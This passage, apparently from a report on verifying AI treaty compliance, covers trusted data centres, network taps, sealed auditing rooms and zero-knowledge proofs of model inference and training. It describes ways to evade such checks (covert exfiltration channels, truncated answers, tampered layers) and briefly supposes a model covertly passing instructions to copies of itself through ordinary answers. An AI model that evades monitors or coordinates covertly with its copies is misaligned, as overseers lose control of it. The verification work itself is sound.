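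Guards can make up for poorly secured chips, because breaking into hardware takes time and equipment, and the other side would be watching. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as "medium" and estimated that it would take one to six years to develop. They would combine better chips with limits on how much information can leave and with on-site staff who have little outside contact. Simpler versions could come sooner if governments wanted them enough. Baker and colleagues list building small, jointly secured clusters as an open challenge.

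The guards cannot rule out tampering that took place before the chips arrived. The two sides could reduce this risk by choosing chips at random from ordinary commercial stock, so that a saboteur would have to compromise a large share of production. The developer would still have to bring its weights to a building that its rival helps to guard, which a state might refuse to do even if the building were very secure.

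### Copying the check onto several machines

If neither side fully trusts any one hardware maker, they could run the same check on machines from several makers and release the result only if it is the same on every machine. This helps the inspector but harms the developer.

Let p be the chance that any one machine is compromised, and suppose the machines are independent. A false result gets out only if all n machines are compromised, which has probability pⁿ. But every machine needs the unencrypted weights to run the check, so one compromised machine may be enough to leak them. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, the figures are:

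| Machines | Chance that all are compromised (false result) | Chance that at least one is compromised (leak) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Using three machines instead of one makes a false result 100 times less likely but almost triples the chance of a leak. A single compromised machine can also block a correct result by returning a different one.

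Much of the benefit disappears if the machines share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three share a flaw, and separate flaws bring each machine's total risk to 10%. The chance of a false result is then about 5% instead of 0.1%, and the chance of a leak is about 19%. Using different brands is therefore not enough if the chips come from the same factory or run the same code.

The figure of 10% may also be far too low for leaks. An inspector from a rival state will want one of the machines to be its own, and the developer has to assume that this machine will leak whatever it can. The developer therefore has to control every channel through which information could leave the machines' room, since more or better machines won't solve the problem.

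### Nuclear information barriers

Arms-control researchers faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. To confirm that a state is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, an inspector can measure the radiation coming from a sealed container. But the detailed radiation spectrum reveals how the warhead is built, so the state cannot let the inspector see it. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally, and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. The state fears that the device will store or transmit the spectrum, and the inspector fears that the state has rigged the device to show green whatever the container holds.

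Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully, and gives the inspector only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the spectrum. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced no electronics that both sides trust, except extremely minimal chips. He cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

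One response has been to use very old parts. Researchers at Princeton University built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975, reasoning that nobody at the time could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine one by one, whereas Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

An AI check can't be nearly as simple as these devices, because it has to run a model with billions of weights and may need new software every few months. The devices analyse a radiation spectrum, which is a short list of numbers, using a program that never has to change. A leak from an AI check would also do more damage, because leaked weights would give a rival state the model itself, while a state that obtained a warhead's spectrum would still have to build the warhead.

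Even a complete set of plans might not reveal sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who showed that a chip factory can plant a fault by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without adding or moving any. Such a fault is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya therefore advises the field to put very little effort into AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Petrie and colleagues take the opposite approach with their sealed enclosure and second processor of open design. Scher and Thiergart rate that approach as "medium" too, with two to five years of development. Its great advantage is that it could work wherever the chips were, without guards. Judging by the nuclear record, Cankaya seems right about the near term, though his alternative needs guards, cameras and special rooms at every site.

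### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's draft gives the full version of the design for rival states mentioned earlier, which records hashes of a data centre's traffic. Each side trusts only the processors it supplies, but both have to trust a few optical parts, which are simple enough to check. A basic fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused so that light entering one comes out of both, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If examining a part would destroy it, the sides can install replaceable ones and take any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

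The recording runs all the time and treats all traffic alike:

1. A customer's question enters a group of AI chips over an optical fibre, and the answer leaves by the same route. A device called a network tap receives a copy of everything that passes.
2. The tap hashes the data in batches. It runs no software and can't tell a question from a file download.
3. The hashes leave on another fibre, which a splitter divides so that the developer sees exactly what the tap sends. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
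4. Before the hashes reach the inspector, a device controlled by the developer turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, at times the developer can choose. This removes any message hidden in the colour or timing of the original light. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's tap, which confirms that the developer has not changed the hashes.
5. Both sides store the hashes. Only the developer keeps the data, along with a list that says which job each stretch of hashes belongs to.

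Each side records when the tap's hashes arrive. The tap does not send the time it computed each hash, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a message. The developer should also salt the hashes, but not with a random number from the inspector's tap, because that number could carry a message too.

These records fix a weakness in the earlier method of replaying customers' answers, in which the developer kept the log and the inspector could not be sure that it contained what customers had really received. The tap commits the developer to the traffic as it passes, before anyone knows which parts the inspector will ask to see.

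*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such taps on every wire that carries information between the data centre and the outside world. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps at this boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times what customers' questions and answers would produce, and nobody has published real traffic figures. It also excludes the cost of guards and auditing rooms. Traffic inside the data centre is much heavier, so monitoring a training run would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps that record only random samples of the internal traffic.

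### The auditing room

The hashes reveal nothing until the inspector asks about them. The answer comes from an isolated room inside the developer's data centre, so the data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

1. The inspector chooses some hashes at random and sends its request into the room over a one-way link. The sending device has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no laser. The developer also watches the link for any light going the wrong way.
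2. The developer supplies the data behind those hashes and the settings needed to replay the job exactly.
3. Splitters feed the same data to three separate computers. The developer trusts one of them, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, replays the job, and tests whether it complied with the agreed rules.
5. The computers compare verdicts. If all three agree, the result leaves by a split and re-emitted signal like the one that carries the hashes.

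The result might list only the hashes that the inspector asked about and, if there is a violation, the hashes of the suspicious data.

A developer that cannot produce the data, or produces data that does not match the hash, fails the check. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the computers give different results from one another, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate the mismatch. An inspector could cause such mismatches on purpose to send itself information one bit at a time, so the two sides need a fault limit like the one described earlier.

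The inspector's computer still receives the developer's secrets, so the room does not reduce the chance that at least one machine would leak them if it could. But to leak them, a machine would now have to get them out of a sealed, guarded room whose only agreed exit both sides watch.

For claim (a), the room must also protect the inspector's secrets from the developer. If the inspector sends its 1,000 secret questions into the room, all three computers receive them, including the developer's. The room is also in the developer's building, where the developer could most easily hide a sensor. Cankaya focuses on protecting the developer and says there is practically no tolerance for leakage to the inspector. A double-blind test would need equally strict protection for the inspector, including a rule that no computer leaves the room until both sides are sure its memory is empty.

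One way to erase a computer is to fill its memory with random data and then ask for the contents of randomly chosen positions, with a time limit too short for it to fetch the answers from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The method cannot rule out spare storage that nobody knows about, so destroying the drives would be safer.

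#### An accelerator that doesn't know the answer

A large model needs fast AI chips, and the inspector may not be able to make its own. Cankaya would let each side use untrusted commercial chips, controlled by a small computer which that side trusts.

To check an answer that a customer received, the small computer gives the fast chip the weights, the question and the settings. The fast chip computes an answer, and the small computer compares it with the answer that the developer claims the model gave. The small computer does not give the fast chip the claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't simply repeat it and has to do the calculation to get a match.

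This works only if the claimed answer is not hidden in the input. In a long conversation, each new question usually arrives with the model's earlier answers attached. If a sabotaged chip replayed the second exchange before the first, it could store the first answer and output it when replaying the first. The small computer should therefore replay exchanges in order and clear the fast chip's memory between them. A dishonest developer could also send itself a customer's question with the expected answer encoded in it, as long as a sabotaged chip could decode it. This requires influence over the chip's maker, which the design assumes the developer might have. Using chips from different makers in the three computers makes this harder.

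The trusted computer can be very small. Cankaya's best example is TrustGuard, a Princeton research project that put a simple device between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The device repeats the processor's arithmetic and lets an output through only after checking it. Its design took 3,543 lines of code, few enough that a mathematical proof of correctness is realistic. But TrustGuard checks an ordinary processor and assumes that everyone trusts the one device. There is less evidence for using different machines. SAFER PATH, a project that spreads a program over untrusted processors, was meant to use different kinds of processor, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip.

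The complete design has not been built. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also assumes that neither side trusts the other's hardware, which shows that others find the approach promising but not that it works.

### Cheats who want to stay hidden

The design assumes that each side is a "covert adversary", a term Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for someone who will cheat only if they can probably avoid being caught, so it does not try to make cheating impossible. This is a weaker opponent than an openly hostile one, such as a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed and can try the same attack thousands of times. A state that wants to stay in a treaty must avoid detection every time. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of detection, a state that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of being caught at least once.

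By the same arithmetic, the inspector needs to check only a small sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all pass, and the checks reliably catch violations, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than one job in 1,000 broke the rules, however large the data centre is. But in a data centre that handles 10 billion requests a day, one in 1,000 is 10 million requests. Sampling can therefore rule out widespread cheating, but a state that needed only a few hundred forbidden answers would almost certainly escape detection.

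Cankaya concedes that attackers can practise in secret on a replica until an attack works reliably. They would still have to defeat several kinds of defence at once on every attempt. False alarms, such as a mismatch caused by a faulty memory chip, would weaken deterrence, as they do in other checks.

The assumption that the threat of a penalty deters cheating seems reasonable for a developer that wants to cheat a little over a long time, but it fits two cases badly. A state whose secret project is about to give it a decisive advantage may no longer care about being caught, because the gain exceeds any penalty. Checks on old records would then come too late. An inspector that wants to steal weights is also hard to deter, because it needs to succeed only once and the developer cannot get the weights back. The developer should therefore rely much more on keeping the room sealed than on the threat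 of a penalty.

#### How well the walls have to work

The design assumes that the developer's servers can communicate with the outside only through the tapped fibres. A cheating developer could try to bypass the taps with radio signals, sound or small changes in power use. Cankaya proposes enclosures, filters on the power lines, and jammers that drown out weak signals. He thinks it would be much easier for these measures to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits per second than to stop it altogether.

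At 1 kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, and sharing the work of a large training run with another site would be impossible. But if each token of text takes about 17 bits, the same channel could carry about 5 million tokens a day. That is more than enough for a secret research group, though far too little for a secret commercial service. Cankaya expects the limit to make undeclared work impractical, but this seems too optimistic if the work is valuable and its results are short.

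A leak of 1 kilobit a second from the auditing room would be disastrous, because the main dimensions of an architecture could be sent in less than a tenth of a second. Cankaya acknowledges that even a few bits could matter. But the room may need only three server racks, so the two sides can shield and guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

A country with many data centres would need many rooms, and each could fail. If each of 50 rooms had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. A single shared room would avoid this, but encrypted data would have to leave the other 49 sites. Cankaya leaves the choice open. A single room seems better if the developer is more worried about the inspector's computers than about its own encryption.

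### Objections to the draft

Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism, and readers objected that parts of the problem lie outside it.

The most serious gap is still unregistered chips, which taps and auditing rooms cannot monitor. Like the draft, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) leaves them outside its scope. One reader argued that monitoring could make the problem worse, because if exact replay made monitored data centres slow and expensive to run, both honest and dishonest users would move their work to unregistered chips. Cankaya's evidence that exact replay adds little overhead to inference answers much of this objection, but the objection still stands for training.

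Chips could report their own location, for example by answering signals from servers around the world, since a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, the same weakness that attestation has. As an alternative, they suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras. This could start immediately and needs no trusted key, but it requires an accurate count of the chips that left the factory.

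Another reader asked whether the design would forbid training one model across several data centres. The traffic between them would be enormous, and some of it could go to an unmonitored site. The reader suggested requiring the hashes of what leaves one data centre to match the hashes of what enters the other. Matching hashes would show that the data arrived unchanged, but a developer could still put its own splitter on the fibre and send a copy to a third site. Cankaya would treat each data centre as a separate island and take unpredictable samples from the links. He also expects data centres to become so large that developers will not need to combine them. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone trying to evade an agreement to spread training across many small sites, because better methods for distributed training could let those sites work as one.

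They also describe a much simpler safeguard, limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal connections and an outside connection fast enough for text but too slow for the updates exchanged in training. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year. It needs no replay and gives the inspector no access to code or weights, so a treaty could start with it. However, it would provide no evidence about claim (a) or (b), and better training methods might eventually work over the slow connection.

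The last objection is that a model could misbehave without its developer's knowledge, whereas Cankaya's two adversaries are both groups of people. Suppose a model uses its ordinary answers to pass instructions to copies of itself elsewhere. The taps would hash those answers correctly, and a replay would reproduce them exactly, because the model did write them. Deterrence might also fail, because the risk of being caught might not change the model's behaviour. The auditing computers could search the recorded answers for signs of such behaviour, but only after the model had sent them, and they would find only the signs that the judging software could recognise. The state that runs the model can still be penalised, which gives it a reason to monitor the model more closely.

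## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of a trusted machine

The auditing room is elaborate because one of its computers belongs to the inspector and has to read the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would make that computer unnecessary. The developer runs the check on its own hardware and produces a proof, a file that the inspector checks on a separate machine without access to the secrets. If the developer altered the computation, the proof would almost certainly fail. The inspector has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the developer's chips. The plan in Cankaya's draft is therefore to replace the auditing room with such proofs if they become practical.

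### How the developer would prove claim (a)

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe such a proof with the equation C(x, w) = y. The developer proves that it knows a secret w that makes the equation true. For claim (a), the parts are:

- C is the public computation. It hashes the weights and compares the hash with the developer's published commitment, runs the model on each question, marks the answers, and outputs 1 if fewer than 50 are harmful.
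- x is the public input, which consists of the commitment, the 1,000 questions and the marking rule.
- w, called the witness, contains the weights, the salt, and every intermediate number that the model computes.
- y is the public result, which is 1 if the model passes.

The developer's software first rewrites C as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a prime p. For other steps, it looks up the answer in a public table of permitted inputs and outputs. It then encodes the witness as a polynomial that satisfies certain equations only if every step is correct, and commits to that polynomial.

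The inspector asks for the polynomial's values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false polynomial matches the right one at a random point less than once in 10 trillion tries. Added random numbers keep the released values from revealing anything about the weights. The developer can avoid a live exchange by deriving the points from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, since it can't control the hash.

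Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives D. If each table has n rows and n columns, this takes about n³ steps. An inspector can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Dr, which takes about 3n² steps and almost always exposes a wrong D. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion. Proof systems use related shortcuts on tables that the inspector never sees.

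### What a proof leaves unsolved

The developer's machine has to read the questions in order to answer them. Claim (a) requires questions that the developer has never seen, but the developer can still meet this requirement by committing to its weights before the inspector sends the questions. It then has to prove the result for those weights, which it can no longer change. A developer that withdraws after reading the questions fails. However, the inspector can use each question only once and has to reveal any dangerous ones to the developer. The developer also learns the marking rule and can train its next model to get around it.

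Secure multi-party computation could keep the questions hidden. The two sides split every secret number into random-looking shares, so that a weight of 7 might become 52 and 56, which add up to 7 modulo 101. Each side holds one share of every weight and every question, and neither can learn anything from its own shares. To add two secret numbers, each side adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the two sides must exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead as significant and attributes much of it to this communication. The basic method also assumes that both sides follow the rules. A developer could supply shares of a safer model, so the joint computation would also have to check the shares against the commitment, which would add to the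 overhead.

A zero-knowledge proof applies only to the weights behind a commitment, so the developer still has to show that customers get the same model. The developer could do so by proving that a sample of customers' answers came from the committed weights, while the network taps independently record what customers received.

In standard systems, C also reveals the architecture because it specifies the number of layers and their sizes. Cankaya's draft mentions a scheme that hides the architecture of convolutional networks (mostly used for images) and leaks only the model's approximate size. No proof can hide what can be inferred from the result itself, so the developer and the inspector still need a release rule.

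### Costs by model size

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is the bottleneck, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). An early system needed about an hour to produce a proof for GPT-2, which has just over 100 million parameters. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports cutting this from 3,601 seconds to 599 on the same machine. Both were general-purpose tools, and software written specifically for language models has done much better. In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). It took about 803 seconds on a graphics card.

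Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single workstation card. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

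| System | Parameters | Proving time on one card | Time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | Yes |

The cards differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. The FlashProve time is an average over a batch of requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

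Sable is unsuitable for a secret model because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all. Solberg intends Sable for auditors of open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof might leak information about them, as Infobae reports.

Proving claim (a) with FlashProve would cost about $5 for 1,000 questions, if each question and its answer total 1,024 tokens. Generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 at $2 an hour. The inspector would download 19 gigabytes of proofs, and checking them would take almost five hours on an ordinary processor. These figures assume that the inspector receives the answers and marks them itself. If the answers have to stay secret, the developer must also run a marking model and prove its output.

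Proving every customer's answer would be hard because FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary inference. It also handles no more than 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain.

An inspector would have to set FlashProve's options carefully. In the main benchmark, each proof covered only one generated token, though checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. For claim (a), a developer could therefore cut off each answer just before the harmful part. The inspector can prevent this by requiring every answer to end with the model's own stop signal or reach an agreed length.

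### The model in the proof and the model on sale

Both new systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version gives the same result every time because it avoids the rounding differences that floating-point numbers cause in ordinary inference, but it is slightly different from the original model.

The difference matters for claim (a). In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports a comparison made for FlashProve in which none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's preferred tokens at every position. A different token early in an answer may lead one version to comply with a request that the other would refuse. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about a product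 that runs the original.

The developer can avoid this by selling the whole-number version. Solberg's software runs it about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one conversation, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32. On two exam-style benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two other models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals. Some developers might accept these losses in speed and accuracy for a regulated product.

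Using whole numbers also makes it possible to cheat. The proof does arithmetic modulo p, so if p were 7, a developer could pass off 1 as the sum of 3 and 5. Sable's p is about 2 billion, and some sums for a long text can reach half of that. Its designer therefore had to prove limits on the size of the numbers at every step, and a single mistake there could let a false proof through. The FlashProve team wrote machine-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but does not promise that the protocol, the paper and the running code all match.

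### Checking a random sample

An inspector who cannot afford to have every answer proved can choose some at random. Suppose that a fraction p of a data centre's recorded jobs broke the rules. (This p has nothing to do with the prime.) A randomly chosen job is innocent with probability 1 − p, so n independent checks miss every violation with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. Ruling out a violation rate of p = 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks, as stated earlier.

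Cankaya's draft applies this to a fleet of 200,000 graphics cards that answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed of 803 seconds per proof, one card produces about 108 proofs a day, so 100 cards, or 0.05% of the fleet, produce about 11,000. If all of those proofs succeed, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules, after checking one in 1.6 million.

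The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The taps recorded every job, since the inspector cannot sample work that left no record.
- The inspector chose the sample at random after the developer had committed to the records.
- A proof can show whether a job followed the rules. This is straightforward if the rule is that only approved models may run, but a rule about the content of answers would require proving a judge's verdict as well.
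- A single violation does little harm, because even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost 5 million.

The estimate is also for a 13-billion-parameter model. For a model 100 times larger, the draft assumes that each proof takes only ten times as long, extrapolating from zkLLM's results on much smaller models. If proving time instead grew in proportion to model size, 100 cards would produce about 108 proofs a day, enough to rule out only violation rates above 2.7%. However, proving has become much faster since zkLLM. At FlashProve's measured speed, a single H100 could prove about 9,300 short requests a day, nearly as many as the draft estimated for 100 cards.

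Sampling is less suitable for the test in claim (a), where a few false answers can change the result. If the model really gave 57 harmful answers, the developer could pass by replacing only eight of them. An inspector who demanded proofs for 200 of the 1,000 answers would miss all eight about 17% of the time. At a few dollars per test, proving every answer makes more sense.

Some systems check only a sample of the steps used to compute an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to all the intermediate numbers and reveal a few of them, which takes milliseconds. But the developer must also reveal the weights involved, so the method doesn't suit a secret model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only selected layers and reports a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model. A developer who had tampered with one layer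 out of 80 would escape a random check of eight layers 90% of the time.

### Proofs about a training run

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder than proving what the model answered. The VeriLoRA system takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, and that step adjusts only a small add-on to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives training figures for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but these are sums of separate measurements of individual operations on synthetic data.

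Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check the pre-training of much larger models, the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data. It has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the starting weights, the dataset, and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification stays secret, so the inspector doesn't learn the architecture.
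2. The inspector picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the developer's cards hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step, and the developer adds the resulting Merkle roots to a chain of hashes. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between machines.
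4. The inspector picks a step and some random numbers computed in it. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the computation, and proves that the chosen numbers fit both the specification and the recorded hashes.

The tap is essential because all the other records come from the developer, who could otherwise invent a consistent history of a run that never happened. But it captures only traffic between machines, not traffic between the cards inside one machine.

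Unlike Sable and FlashProve, this design would check the floating-point arithmetic that the cards actually performed. For each operation, the proof splits the numbers into sign, exponent and digits and shows that the card rounded correctly. This rules out the shortcut for checking table multiplication, because A(Br) and Dr are rounded differently and may differ even when D is right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead recompute randomly chosen entries of D. With 4,605 entries, a change that affects 1% of the table goes undetected with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Catching a change that affects only 0.1% with the same certainty requires ten times as many entries.

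The proofs can also include a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and show that it stays below a legal limit. This seems the most promising use. A developer that ran extra training steps would produce extra network traffic, which the tap would count. One that trained on twice the declared data would fail at least one of seven random checks 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks for such a claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

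Most of their other figures are also estimates. The table uses a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model as its example.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
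| Proving one full training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 cards, or $14,000 | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| All the inspector's checks during the run | About $326,000 | Estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The measured slowdown is useful even without the proofs, because it suggests that training can be exactly repeatable on one type of card with far less than the fivefold overhead of Open-1B, which had to produce the same bits on every type of machine. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test used only eight cards, far fewer than a large cluster has. Making large transfers repeatable cut communication speed by at least 64% for one common way of dividing a layer among cards, and the faster software the researchers propose doesn't exist yet.

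The estimates for the proofs are much less certain. Nobody has proved the backward pass of a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The seven hours also cover a batch of only 2,048 tokens, whereas a run of this size would process millions at each step. An inspector could choose small batches at random, but each proof would then cover only a tiny part of a step.

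The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also expect hardware faults to cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a cheater could try to disguise changes as faults. Given these problems, 36 months seems optimistic.

For claim (b), proving that the committed dataset contains no exact copy of a listed document may be the easier part. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of a standard hash function, which processes 64 bytes. At that speed, proving the hashes of 60 terabytes of text would take about a month on one card, not counting the work of committing to the computation and searching the text. The harder part is proving that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else, because sampled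 proofs, like sampled replays, would probably miss a listed document used in a single training step.
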